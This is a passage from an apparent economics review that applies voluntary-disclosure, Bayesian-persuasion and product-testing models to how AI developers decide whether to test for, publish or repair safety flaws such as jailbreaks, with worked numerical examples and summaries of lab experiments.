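Disclosing a flaw can help attackers, and the size of this cost depends heavily on how much detail the developer gives and when. A developer can often report that a jailbreak exists without publishing it, and disclosure helps attackers less once the developer has fixed the weakness. It may also help them less as AI improves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release powerful AI models, argues that as AI drives the cost of search towards zero, attackers will find flaws whether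 or not anybody discloses them. That seems more plausible for the model FAR.AI broke for $58 than for the two on which it found no universal jailbreak.

Publishing can also give plaintiffs evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) describes research on securities fraud suits, which found that defendant firms that had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls were more likely to fare badly. Firms in deeper trouble may have had more to explain, so this doesn't prove that disclosure hurt them, but a cautious company lawyer may still advise disclosing less.

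Paying for an outside evaluation is another costly way to inform the public. Kartik and colleagues (2020) show that fewer firms volunteer for a test as it becomes more informative. A firm that is only just willing to take the test is worse than the average firm that takes it, so it expects an accurate test to lower the audience's opinion of it. Stricter voluntary audits might therefore attract fewer AI developers.

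A developer that instead hides a flaw risks fines for failing to report it, leaks by employees, and a loss of trust if an outsider shows that the developer knew and said nothing. Statutes set some of these consequences, and others depend partly on how many people know about the flaw.

Lawsuits can make both hiding and disclosing costly, since plaintiffs can sue over what a company hid and use what it published against it. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023) model shareholder suits as having a deterrence effect, which encourages firms to disclose bad news, and an insurance effect, which discourages it. In their model, lower litigation risk makes firms disclose less of their very bad news but more of their mildly bad news. Stronger liability might likewise lead AI developers to disclose more of their worst findings but fewer of their moderate ones.

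Cheaper outside search makes a developer more likely to be caught hiding a finding, which can change whether hiding or disclosing costs more. Suppose publishing a finding costs the developer 0.08, and getting caught hiding it costs 0.20. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding costs 0.04 on average. Disclosing then costs 0.04 more than hiding, and separate outside evidence discourages disclosure. If the chance rises to 60%, hiding costs 0.12 on average, and outside evidence encourages disclosure. The switch happens at 40%. This example extends the model of Kartik and colleagues, who treat the cost as fixed, but it suggests that outside discovery could discourage disclosure while discovery is rare and encourage it once discovery is common.

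Whether disclosing or hiding is costlier probably depends on the finding. For an unfixed jailbreak, the cost of publishing is likely to be larger. For a dangerous-capability score that hundreds of employees have seen, the cost of hiding could be larger, especially if the developer has promised to run the test. The models without costs gave the opposite pattern, in which leaked scores reduce disclosure and newly discovered weaknesses may increase it. So the type of finding alone may not be enough to predict a developer's response.

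### Waiting for outside news, or publishing first

When outside news is coming, a developer must also decide when to disclose. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) presents a model in which a firm can disclose before or after a public announcement about market conditions. Waiting has value because disclosure is irreversible.

Suppose a developer has a result worth 0.6 if published, and silence is worth 0.5 today. An outside benchmark due next month will move the value of silence to either 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. If the developer waits, it gets 0.5 this month instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.10. Next month it can stay silent if silence is worth 0.7 and publish if silence is worth 0.3, which averages 0.65, a gain of 0.05 over publishing now. The developer waits if it cares more than twice as much about the period after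 the benchmark as about this month.

Firms may therefore stop disclosing before an expected announcement, which Acharya calls an "information blackout", and then disclose immediately if the announced news is bad enough. In data on AI developers, a burst of disclosure after a critical outside report could look like crowding in, even though the developer had also been silent because it expected the report.

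*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies firms that may publish their own bad news before somebody else does. One example is Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline. An outside study linked the drug to heart attacks in 2007. Four employees told the US government that the company had concealed two earlier internal studies, and in 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion.

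In the model, a product starts out sound but may develop a fault that only the firm can see. Outsiders discover faults at random times, and the firm pays a penalty if they catch it hiding one. Admitting a fault is free, but proving that the product is still sound costs money.

In equilibrium, a faulty firm admits its fault only some of the time, even though admitting it avoids the penalty. If everyone expected the firm to admit a fault today, they would take silence as proof that the product was sound, and the firm's reputation would jump. The faulty firm would then prefer to stay silent. If faults are permanent and proving soundness is expensive enough, the audience's confidence gradually falls until it equals the outsiders' rate of discovery multiplied by the penalty. From then on, a faulty firm admits its fault at random, just often enough to stop confidence from falling further.

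Suppose faults appear about once a year, and getting caught does as much harm as losing six months of a perfect reputation. If outsiders take an average of a year to find a fault, no faulty firm confesses during the first year, while confidence falls to 0.5. After that, a faulty firm takes another year on average to confess, unless an outsider finds the fault first. If outsiders find faults 60% faster, confessions begin after about three months, when confidence is still 0.8, and a faulty firm then takes about three and a half months on average to confess. Faster discovery always makes confessions begin sooner in this example, but it doesn't always raise the rate of confession after that.

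The threat of exposure also leads firms to disclose less good news. A firm with a sound product no longer pays to prove it, because its silence is now taken as a good sign. AI developers under the same threat might similarly report more incidents but publish fewer reassuring test results, so the length of their system cards would be a poor measure of the effect.

Marinovic and Varas also consider an outsider who pays to search and earns a reward for proving that the firm hid a fault. If the cost of search falls from half the reward to a fifth, the outsider starts searching when confidence is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and with the penalty in the example above, discovery becomes 60% faster. The public therefore learns of a fault sooner when search is cheaper. Some concealment always remains, because nobody would pay to investigate a firm that always disclosed its faults.

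In the model, firms also hold back bad news about products that will soon lose their value. For example, it predicts that a firm whose drug patent expires on a known date will release bad news shortly before then, when it has less profit left to protect. Nobody had tested this prediction when Marinovic and Varas published it. AI models can lose much of their commercial value when a successor arrives, so developers may have a similar reason to wait until a new model is nearly ready before disclosing the old one's flaws.

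## Models of cheaper checking, and who gains from it

So far the audience has had to wait for the developer or an outsider to publish something, but often it can also look for flaws itself. A hospital choosing an AI model to summarise patient notes can run its own trials before signing a contract, and better testing tools make those trials cheaper. Economists study this situation with persuasion models, in which a sender decides how much to reveal and the audience then decides whether to pay for a check before acting.

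### Choosing the test before seeing the result

In Dye's model, the manager sees the news and then decides whether to publish it. In a persuasion model, the developer chooses a test before knowing how its AI model will do, and the result becomes public whatever it is. The developer can't hide a bad result, but it can choose a test that rarely produces one. More disclosure in a persuasion model therefore means a more informative test.

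Suppose customers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is safe, and they will adopt it only if that chance is at least 50%. A perfectly accurate test would lead them to adopt it 20% of the time. The developer does better with a lenient test that passes every safe model and a quarter of the unsafe ones. The model then passes 40% of the time, and if it passes, it has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for customers to adopt it. Customers know the test is lenient, but they can't do better by ignoring it.

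Checking by customers can hurt or help the developer. If the model passes a test, a customer may still check it, find that it is unsafe and reject it. If the test result is discouraging, or there was no test, a customer may check the model, find that it is safe and adopt it. The developer then gains a customer without paying to persuade anyone.

In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) work out which effect is larger. In their basic model, a customer loses 1 by adopting an unsafe AI model or turning down a safe one. A check always reveals whether the AI model is safe. Its cost to a customer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/r, so a higher r means cheaper checking. Customers check when the cost is less than their chance of choosing wrongly without a check.

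The developer's payoff is the share of customers who adopt the model, minus the cost of the test. That cost is a price, κ, multiplied by the variance of the beliefs that the test produces. The lenient test moves customers' belief from 20% to either 0% or 50%. The variance is 0.06, so the test costs 0.15 when κ = 2.5.

### When disclosure grows and when it shrinks

If all customers have the same 50% standard, the effect of cheaper checking on the developer's test depends on whether κ is above or below 2. Below 2, cheaper checking leaves the test unchanged or makes it stricter, because a pass on a stricter test survives more checks and the developer can afford the extra strictness. Above 2, it leaves the test unchanged or makes it less informative, because the developer saves money by testing less and letting customers find out for themselves.

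The table applies Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas to three cases in which customers start at 20%. The arrows show what happens as checking gets cheaper.

| Case | r | Chance the model is safe after a good result | Customers who check | Customers' expected loss | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test (κ = 0.5), same standard | 1.5 → 2 | 50% → 63% | 30% → 23% | 0.125 → 0.074 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
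| Expensive test (κ = 2.5), same standard | 1.2 → 2 | 50% → no test | 24% → 40% | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Mid-priced test (κ = 1), varied standards | 1 → 2 | 42% → 35% | 14% → 32% | 0.118 → 0.108 | 0.142 → 0.149 |

With the cheap test, lowering the cost of checking leads the developer to disclose more and makes customers better off. Only the developer loses. Customers also check less often, because a pass has become more reliable.

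Everybody is worse off with the expensive test. At r = 1.2, the developer runs the lenient test. After a pass, 60% of customers check the model, and half of those find that it is unsafe and don't adopt it. The remaining 70% of customers adopt it, so overall adoption is 0.28. The developer keeps 0.13 after paying for the test, while customers lose 0.08 from adopting unsafe models and spend 0.06 on checks.

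At r = 2 the developer runs no test. The same lenient test would now earn it only 0.05, since every customer would check after a pass and half would leave. Without a test, 40% of customers check, a fifth of them find that the model is safe, and the developer earns 0.08 with no testing costs. Customers spend less on checks (0.04) but lose 0.12 by turning down safe models they didn't check. The share of customers who end up certain of the truth falls from 84% to 40%, because everyone used to learn from a failed test that the model was unsafe. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that such a case exists for every starting belief below 50%, and that it still exists when customers' standards differ slightly.

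The damage is limited to a middle range of checking costs. As r rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the developer keeps the same test and customers' loss falls to 0.125. The developer then weakens the test and stops testing at about r = 1.89, where customers' loss peaks at 0.162. But a customer can always check, so the average loss can never exceed the average cost of a check. That cost is still 0.25 at r = 2, but once it drops below 0.125, customers must be better off than at any point in this example, whatever the developer does.

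### How the developer can gain by disclosing less

In the third case, customers' standards vary but cluster around 50%, and the developer gains from cheaper checking while disclosing less. It saves 0.015 on its test and loses only about 0.008 in adoption, because more customers who would have turned the model down now discover that it is safe. Customers also gain on average, so less disclosure doesn't have to leave them worse off, even when the developer cuts back because they can check.

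Differences between customers also make reduced disclosure more likely. With the standards in the third case, disclosure can start to shrink once κ passes about 0.22, where the test costs the developer about 10% of what adoption brings in. With a single standard, the test would have to cost about 60%. AI customers do have different standards, since a hospital needs more reassurance than someone writing a birthday poem. But the effect depends on how those standards are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the customers gained through checking exactly offset those lost, and a developer with any positive test cost discloses nothing.

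Even a tenth of revenue seems high for an AI safety test. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 were a big effort, but computing and staff costs alone probably don't come near that share for a leading model. The case for reduced disclosure is stronger if κ includes other costs of publishing, such as giving away trade secrets. As in Kartik and colleagues' model, costly disclosure makes outside information likely to replace the developer's own, though through a different mechanism.

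### If disclosure is free

*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) models a developer that can run any test at no cost and customers who can then buy as much extra information as they like, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The developer can do at least as well by supplying whatever customers would have gone on to discover as by leaving them to find it, so there is always an equilibrium in which customers buy no extra information.

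The possibility of checking still affects how informative a pass must be. Suppose the same customers start at a 20% chance of safety and require 50% to adopt, and the cost of checking is based on the standard entropy measure of uncertainty. If checking is impossible, a pass needs to mean only a 50% chance of safety. If a full check costs 0.69 for someone at 50%, a pass has to mean 73%, or customers will investigate further. At half that cost, it has to mean 88%. Across these three cases, adoption falls from 40% to 27% to 23%, and customers' expected loss falls from 0.20 to 0.07 to 0.03. So even if AI customers weren't visibly checking, that wouldn't prove that their ability to check has no effect on developers.

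Matysková and Montes prove that cheaper checking never helps the developer. It never hurts customers either when there are two possible states and two possible actions, provided that the developer has something to gain from persuasion, but it can hurt them when there are more actions. In their example, customers choose among strong and mild actions in either direction, and they react more strongly to news than the developer would like. The developer stays vague to prevent an extreme reaction. As checking gets cheaper, it has to become vaguer, because a clear hint would prompt customers to investigate and then react too strongly for the developer's liking. The developer reveals everything only when checking is very cheap.

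This could well happen with AI. A regulator can ignore a worrying test result, ask for a fix, restrict the model or ban it. A developer that would accept a fix but fears a ban has a reason to be vague about the result, and a moderate improvement in the regulator's own testing could make the developer vaguer.

Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, also assumes that disclosure is free, but in this model checks sometimes fail. In Yang's example, an online platform recommends products to a customer. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the price is 0.6. If the customer can't check, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. The average recommended product is then worth exactly its price, so the platform makes a sale 80% of the time and the customer gains nothing.

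Now suppose a check costs 0.01 and works 90% of the time. The platform recommends only products above 0.34, and it marks those between 0.50 and 0.92 as safe to buy without checking. It groups the best products, above 0.92, with the doubtful ones between 0.34 and 0.50, and the customer checks these before buying. Sales fall to 51.6%, and the customer's average gain rises from zero to 0.0755. Yang proves that cheaper or more reliable checks never help the sender, and that the sender discloses more when customers can choose to check than when they learn the truth by chance.

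Cheaper checking benefits the developer only when disclosure costs it something. If testing is free, the developer can announce good news to all customers itself, so it has no reason to leave them to discover it.

Disclosure can also move outside research from one subject to another. *On the voluntary disclosure of redundant information* (Banerjee, Breon-Drish and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of share trading in which a firm announces that it has a short-term project. Early investors then trade less aggressively, so the share price reveals less, and later investors do more research into the firm's long-term prospects.

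### Shopping among several sellers

Customers can also compare developers, so the cost of looking at one more product matters. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (Boleslavsky and Krasteva, 2026) divides buyers into selective ones, who have no search cost and look at every product, and casual ones, who have a search cost for each look and stop when they see something good enough. Sellers decide how much a buyer learns from a look, for example through a free trial.

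A seller wants to be candid with selective buyers, because it needs to stand out when its product suits them. It prefers to be vague with casual buyers, so that a product slightly below the point at which they would stop searching looks slightly above it. In equilibrium, sellers are always vague about something, even when there are very many sellers.

Cheaper search can make this worse. When search is very expensive, casual buyers accept almost anything, so sellers can keep them by blurring their disclosures only slightly. As the cost falls from that level, casual buyers get pickier, sellers have to blur more, and selective buyers end up less well informed. Disclosure approaches completeness again only when search becomes nearly free.

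In *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search*, Hwang and Hwang (2025) find, more intuitively, that higher search costs reduce the most disclosure that competition can sustain. Their buyers have a continuous range of search costs, with no large group that looks at everything. The AI market looks more like Boleslavsky and Krasteva's, since big companies benchmark every leading model while other people use whichever chatbot they tried first. But both papers are about how well a product suits an individual buyer. Buyers can learn that from a free trial, but a week of ordinary use would teach them little about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

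### Free riding on shared findings

If customers can pass on what they find, each has less reason to check. Lukyanov and Safaryan add this sharing to their model by letting each finding reach all other customers with some probability. Customers decide at the same time whether to check, so nobody can wait to see what the others discover.

Suppose two customers each think there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, and each would check 80% of the time if findings stayed private. If every finding reaches both, each checks only 44% of the time. A customer's chance of learning the truth, from either customer's check, falls from 80% to 69%, so free riding removes more information than sharing adds. Yet the average loss per customer falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

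For example, suppose a check would cost a customer 0.30. Without sharing, the customer checks, because acting without a check means an expected loss of 0.50. With sharing, there is a 44% chance that the other customer supplies the answer, so the expected loss from not checking falls to 0.28. The customer stops checking and is slightly better off, though less likely to learn the truth. If the two customers would have checked less than about 62% of the time without sharing, full sharing improves both their information and their welfare.

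Customers do far better in large audiences. Among 1,000 such customers with full sharing, only about five would check, but each customer would have a better than 99% chance of learning the truth. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that when the audience is large enough, a developer discloses nothing if testing costs it anything at all, yet customers still learn almost everything. Outside discovery then completely replaces disclosure, with almost no loss to customers.

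That result applies better to cheap jailbreaks than to expensive ones. It assumes that findings reach everybody and that a few customers can check at almost no cost. FAR.AI's leaderboard meets the first condition, at least for people who follow leaderboards like it. The second seems reasonable for a model that costs $58 to break, but not for one that FAR.AI estimated would cost more than $14,000. If every check is expensive, all 1,000 customers may leave it to somebody else.

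Lukyanov and Safaryan also find a range of test costs in which cheaper checking makes the developer disclose less, while wider sharing makes it disclose more, and the developer gains from both. They prove this only for small amounts of sharing and a narrow range of costs. Still, the result suggests that a free testing tool and a public database of flaws could affect developers differently.

### How well AI customers fit the assumptions

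The assumption of advance commitment fits AI worst. Developers do promise some tests before they know the results, but they usually write the system card afterwards and can decide then what to leave out. The models in which silence may hide bad news fit those omissions better.

The lack of commitment may matter less than it seems. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) shows that a sender with provable evidence can do as well without committing in advance if the audience has two choices, the sender always wants the same one, and there are enough possible states of the world. The result doesn't cover audiences that can check for themselves, or cases where a model is simply safe or unsafe, because two states are too few.

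Easier checking may be more valuable when commitment is weak. Zhou, in *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, studies senders who aren't fully bound by the plan they announced. In both the theory and an experiment, easier checking improved communication a lot when commitment was weak and only a little when it was strong, though audiences reacted less than the theory predicted. AI developers seem closer to the weak-commitment case.

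Customers might also be able to commit to a rate of checking. In a model by Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, the audience sees the sender's plan and then chooses how likely it is to check, before seeing the result. This can make disclosure more informative and improve the audience's decisions. A government that buys a lot of AI has leverage that individual users lack, and could try something similar by fixing an audit rate once a developer has announced its tests.

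Checks of AI models are also far from perfect. They can prove that a safeguard can fail, by finding a jailbreak, but not that it always works. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the developer gains when customers check an AI model they are unsure about and learn for certain that it is good. A customer can come close to that certainty by trying out a model's translations, but not by trying to break its safeguards. The developer's incentive to leave discovery to customers is therefore probably weaker for safety than for usefulness.

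Customers in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model also start out unwilling to adopt, whereas many AI customers already use the product. If customers in the expensive-test example start at 80% instead of 20%, they adopt without a test, so the developer runs none at either checking cost. Cheaper checking therefore displaces no disclosure, and customers' expected loss falls from 0.176 to 0.160.

Finally, these models count only the losses of the people who decide whether to use the product. Bystanders can also suffer when an AI model helps with a cyberattack, and counting their losses can turn the net loss from cheaper checking in the expensive-test example into a net gain. Before checking got cheaper, 8% of customers adopted an unsafe model. Afterwards none did, because nobody adopted without checking first, and customers' extra losses came entirely from turning down safe models. If each unsafe adoption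 harms bystanders at least a quarter as much as it harms the customer, the reduction in bystander harm offsets the customers' extra loss of 0.02. Counting the developer's loss too would mean that bystander harm had to be larger to offset both losses.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of biased news sources. Adding a second source with the opposite bias can improve the audience's decisions without raising total welfare, because the audience considers only its own payoff.

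Customers who consider only their own payoff will also check too little for flaws that mainly hurt other people. A company buying a customer-service bot has good reason to test whether it invents refund policies, but much less reason to test whether it would explain how to culture a pathogen. Some users would even prefer a model with weaker safeguards. Making checks cheaper for customers may do little to uncover such flaws unless someone else, such as a government institute or a nonprofit laboratory, is willing to run the checks.

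## Models of whether developers test and repair

In the models so far, a developer already has results or chooses a test whose outcome everyone will see. A developer can also decline to test, or test in secret and withhold the result. A rule that forces developers to publish bad results gives them a reason to avoid tests that could reveal flaws.

### How disclosure rules affect testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller will test and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if disclosure is mandatory. Suppose testing is free and disclosure is voluntary. If buyers treated a silent seller's product as average, the seller would test secretly, publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers would therefore distrust silence, and the unraveling in Grossman's apple market would lead the seller to test and publish.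 If disclosure is mandatory, a law-abiding seller who says nothing can't have tested, so buyers treat the product as average and the seller can safely skip testing.

More testing isn't always good, though. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure makes sellers spend too much on information. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 10 or 6, and the buyer would want it either way. A test has no social value because it changes only the price. But if buyers pay 8 for a product with no published test, a seller who tests and publishes only good results gets 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9. The seller would therefore pay up to 1 for the test. With a duty to disclose, the average price is 8 with or without the test, so the seller has no reason to test.

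The seller in Shavell's model has all the bargaining power and captures the full benefit of useful information. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), customers keep some of that benefit, so firms may test too little. If demand is linear, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the firm as to society. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive because a firm can withhold bad results, and customers can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested.

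The paper's two main examples show that either rule can be better. In both, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6, and a test costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

| Chance that harm is low | Disclosure | Value of a test to the firm | Firms that test | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mandatory | 0.22 | Half | 0.79 |
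| 80% | Voluntary | 0.53 | Half | 0.70 |
| 25% | Mandatory | 0.175 | None | 0.150 |
| 25% | Voluntary | 0.218 | Half | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same firms test under both rules, so it's better to make them publish everything. In the second, a duty to disclose stops all testing, and customers never learn of the good results that would have led more of them to buy. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the two rules are equivalent if firms must compensate customers for all harm, since customers then have no reason to care about the risk. Full compensation seems unlikely for the worst harms from AI.

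The firms in these models know nothing about their own product before they test it, but an AI developer usually has some idea from earlier models and training. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) considers a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor before selling. If the law requires owners to disclose the survey, those with strong suspicions may skip it so that buyers can't tell them from less worried owners. More confident owners still pay for surveys, but theirs are less useful. A duty to disclose AI test results could similarly discourage testing by the developers most likely to find flaws.

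Under voluntary disclosure, more owners investigate, but they hide bad news, so the buyer may not know to make repairs. The extra investigation is more valuable if the seller can make the repairs before the sale. This fits AI well, since developers normally fix their own models. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose only after the sale, which encourages more investigation than a duty to disclose beforehand but less than voluntary disclosure. A duty to report flaws after a model's release would be roughly equivalent.

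### Should outsiders see how much a developer tests?

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's (2022) model, from *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, a developer chooses how much to test and then decides whether to pay for certification of the result. More precise tests cost more. The audience does at least as well, and sometimes better, if it can't see how much testing took place.

In their example, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer's payoff is the audience's guess about quality minus the developer's costs. Suppose certification costs 0.2 and a test costs 0.2 times the variance of the beliefs it produces. If the audience can see the testing, its guess will average 0.5 whatever test the developer runs, so testing only adds to the developer's costs. The developer therefore runs no test, and the audience's mean squared error is 0.083.

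If the audience can't see the testing, the developer is tempted to test secretly. It ends up testing whether quality exceeds 0.375, certifying a pass and hiding a fail. The audience's error falls to 0.025, but the developer's payoff also falls, from 0.50 to 0.36, so it would have preferred to commit to not testing.

The developer never learns more than pass or fail, because extra detail costs money and doesn't improve the audience's average opinion. In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) likewise find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to reveal, and argue that a social planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass.

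In Ebert and Schneider's model, revealing that a test took place encourages the developer to publish the result, which supports having a public register of evaluations. But in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the same transparency could stop the developer from testing at all. Limiting the register to tests that developers have to run would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to choose the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

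Whitmeyer and Zhang also assume that the developer starts out knowing no more than the audience. If developers privately suspect flaws, visibly refusing to test may look bad, so transparency could encourage testing.

### How outside discovery changes the incentive to test

Neither Whitmeyer and Zhang nor Polinsky and Shavell include an outsider who might find the truth independently, but it is easy to add one to their examples. Suppose an outsider sometimes reveals the true quality before the audience acts, whether or not the developer tested. Certification then gains the developer less, because the audience might have learned the good news anyway, but testing and certification cost as much as before. In the secret-testing example, the results are:

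| Chance that the outsider reveals the truth | Quality that the developer certifies | Audience's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 0.375 | 0.025 |
| 30% | Above 0.60 | 0.016 |
| 40% | Above 0.75 | 0.022 |
| 50% | None, because it runs no test | 0.042 |
| 80% | None, because it runs no test | 0.017 |

Between about 42% and 70%, the audience is worse informed than it would be with no outsider. In this model the developer stops looking for flaws, whereas in Frenkel and colleagues' basic model it only stops publishing results that barely matter.

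The outsider leaves the audience less informed only when testing and certification costs are high. If both cost a tenth as much, the developer stops testing only once the outsider reveals the truth at least 95% of the time, and the audience is always better informed with the outsider. A certification cost equal to a fifth of the gap between the worst and best possible reputations seems high for an AI developer, unless it includes the loss of trade secrets or legal exposure.

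Less testing can also be efficient. In Polinsky and Shavell's second example, with voluntary disclosure, all the firms stop testing if an outsider reveals the harm 10% of the time. The public learns the harm for 10% of products instead of 12.5%, yet welfare rises from 0.163 to 0.173 because firms save the cost of testing. The gain disappears if the outsider spends more than 0.01 per product.

The analysis so far leaves out repair, which gives a developer another reason to test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. A test that would find the flaw costs 1, fixing it costs 2, and the developer loses 20 in total if an outsider publishes it before it is fixed. Since one test in five finds a flaw on average, testing costs 5 per flaw found, and finding and fixing a flaw costs 7. The developer therefore tests if the chance of outside discovery is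 above 35%. If a duty to disclose adds a cost of 5 for each flaw the developer finds, it tests only if that chance is above 60%. A duty to disclose discourages testing less when outsiders are likely to find the flaw anyway, because the developer can no longer avoid the loss by not looking for the flaw.

Outsiders who report privately can instead lead the developer to leave the search to them. If a private report costs the developer only 4, including the fix, and finding and fixing the flaw on its own costs 7, it would rather wait for a report, even if outsiders find every flaw. Customers use a flawed model in the meantime.

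A greater chance of getting caught doesn't always make a duty to disclose more effective, either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies sellers who owe damages to buyers if they are caught withholding an estimate of a product's value. Sellers disclose less often when either the damages or the chance of getting caught goes up. One explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more profitable. In the uniform example from Dye's earlier model, if sellers expect to repay half of any overcharge, the threshold above which they disclose rises from 0.414 to 0.449. A fine paid to the government wouldn't raise the price in this way.

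### When to publish a flaw

Once an outsider has found a flaw, publishing it can push the developer to fix it sooner but can also help attackers. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a public body that gives a software vendor a grace period to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of the period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch.

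A simplified example shows when a grace period works best. Suppose an unrepaired flaw does 1 unit of harm per week while it is secret, because some attackers find it themselves, and 16 units per week once it is public. Repairing it within *t* weeks costs the developer 16/*t* units, and the developer bears a quarter of the harm.

| Policy | Time to repair | Repair cost | Total harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
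| Instant publication | 2 weeks | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Four-week grace period | 4 weeks | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Secrecy | 8 weeks | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If the flaw is kept secret, the developer takes too long to repair it because other people bear most of the harm. Publishing it immediately leads to the fastest repair, but attackers have two weeks to use the flaw. With a four-week deadline, the developer finishes the repair just in time, because missing the deadline would expose the developer to much greater harm.

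Suppose a repair that takes *t* weeks costs K/*t*, a flaw does weekly harm *s* while secret and *m* once public, and the developer bears a share λ of the harm. The developer repairs the flaw after √(K/λs) weeks under secrecy and √(K/λm) weeks under instant publication. The best grace period before publication is √(K/s) weeks, or √(K/λm) if that is longer, because the developer would miss a shorter deadline. A grace period beats both alternatives whenever publication increases weekly harm and the developer bears only part of it. If the developer bore all the harm, secrecy would do just as well. Instant publication is best only if it reduces weekly harm, for instance because attackers are already using the flaw and users can protect themselves once they know.

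The best grace period is shorter when attackers can find flaws more easily or developers can repair them more easily. For example, if easier search means a secret flaw does 4 units of harm per week instead of 1, the best period falls from four weeks to two.

Repairs may not reach every customer, however. *Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) studies vendors deciding whether to disclose flaws in software they have already sold. In its model, an update protects only the customers who install it, while disclosure helps hackers reverse-engineer the flaw. If attackers have a 30% chance of finding a flaw themselves and a 90% chance once the vendor discloses it, disclosure reduces expected harm only if more than two-thirds of customers install the update. If attackers' own chance rises to 60%, the threshold falls to one-third. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*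 models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and similarly concludes that disclosure can be optimal only when the hacker's search cost is small.

The installation problem mostly disappears when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because one update reaches every user. It is much worse for open-weight models, since nobody can make people replace the copies they have downloaded.

Both examples also assume that the repair works. UK AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards before launch, so a fix for one jailbreak may not stop similar ones. Publishing the full attack, rather than only reporting that the safeguard failed, could then help attackers even after the grace period ends.

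### Adding up the gains and losses

More outside discovery has at least five effects on welfare, and none of these models covers them all.

| Effect | Models that leave it out |
|---|---|
| Better decisions by customers and regulators | Arora and colleagues |
| Faster repair | Frenkel and colleagues; Kartik and colleagues; Lukyanov and Safaryan; Polinsky and Shavell; Whitmeyer and Zhang |
| Duplicated search by developers and outsiders | Frenkel and colleagues; Kartik and colleagues; Arora and colleagues. Polinsky and Shavell and Whitmeyer and Zhang count only the developer's testing costs |
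| Misuse before repair | All the models of disclosure, persuasion and testing |
| Weaker or stronger incentives to build safely | Frenkel and colleagues; Kartik and colleagues; Lukyanov and Safaryan; Whitmeyer and Zhang; Arora and colleagues. Polinsky and Shavell include care in manufacturing, but the disclosure rule doesn't affect it |

Duplicated search is only partly wasteful, because a second search can catch an error or confirm a claim that customers would otherwise doubt. Misuse may matter most for dangerous capabilities, where the harm from one successful attack could outweigh the benefit of many better purchasing decisions.

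The effect of outside discovery on safe design depends on whether outsiders publish their findings immediately or report them privately. In the invented example with the 20% chance of a flaw, suppose outsiders find half of all flaws and the developer has no duty to disclose. Halving the chance of a flaw would save the developer 0.4 if outsiders publish immediately, but only 0.2 if they report privately. The developer therefore loses less by releasing a flawed model and fixing it later when outsiders report privately.

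## Laboratory experiments on voluntary disclosure

Most of these models assume that the audience knows what a developer's silence means, and that the developer knows how the audience will interpret it. Economists test both assumptions by paying people to play simplified versions of the games.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports one of the simplest experiments on voluntary disclosure. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can report it or stay silent, but can't lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. Everyone knows that the sender has a number, so unraveling should lead senders to report every number above 1.

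Senders reported good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld a number, unless they got repeated feedback.

So the senders understood the game. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2. The right guess after silence is then 1.5, and a sender with a 2 would do better to report it. Hiding a 2 benefits the sender only if receivers tend to guess above 2, which is too high. Farina and Leccese (2025) write in *Hiding a Flaw?* that experiments usually find this same combination of frequent withholding and over-optimistic receivers when a product has only one attribute that matters.

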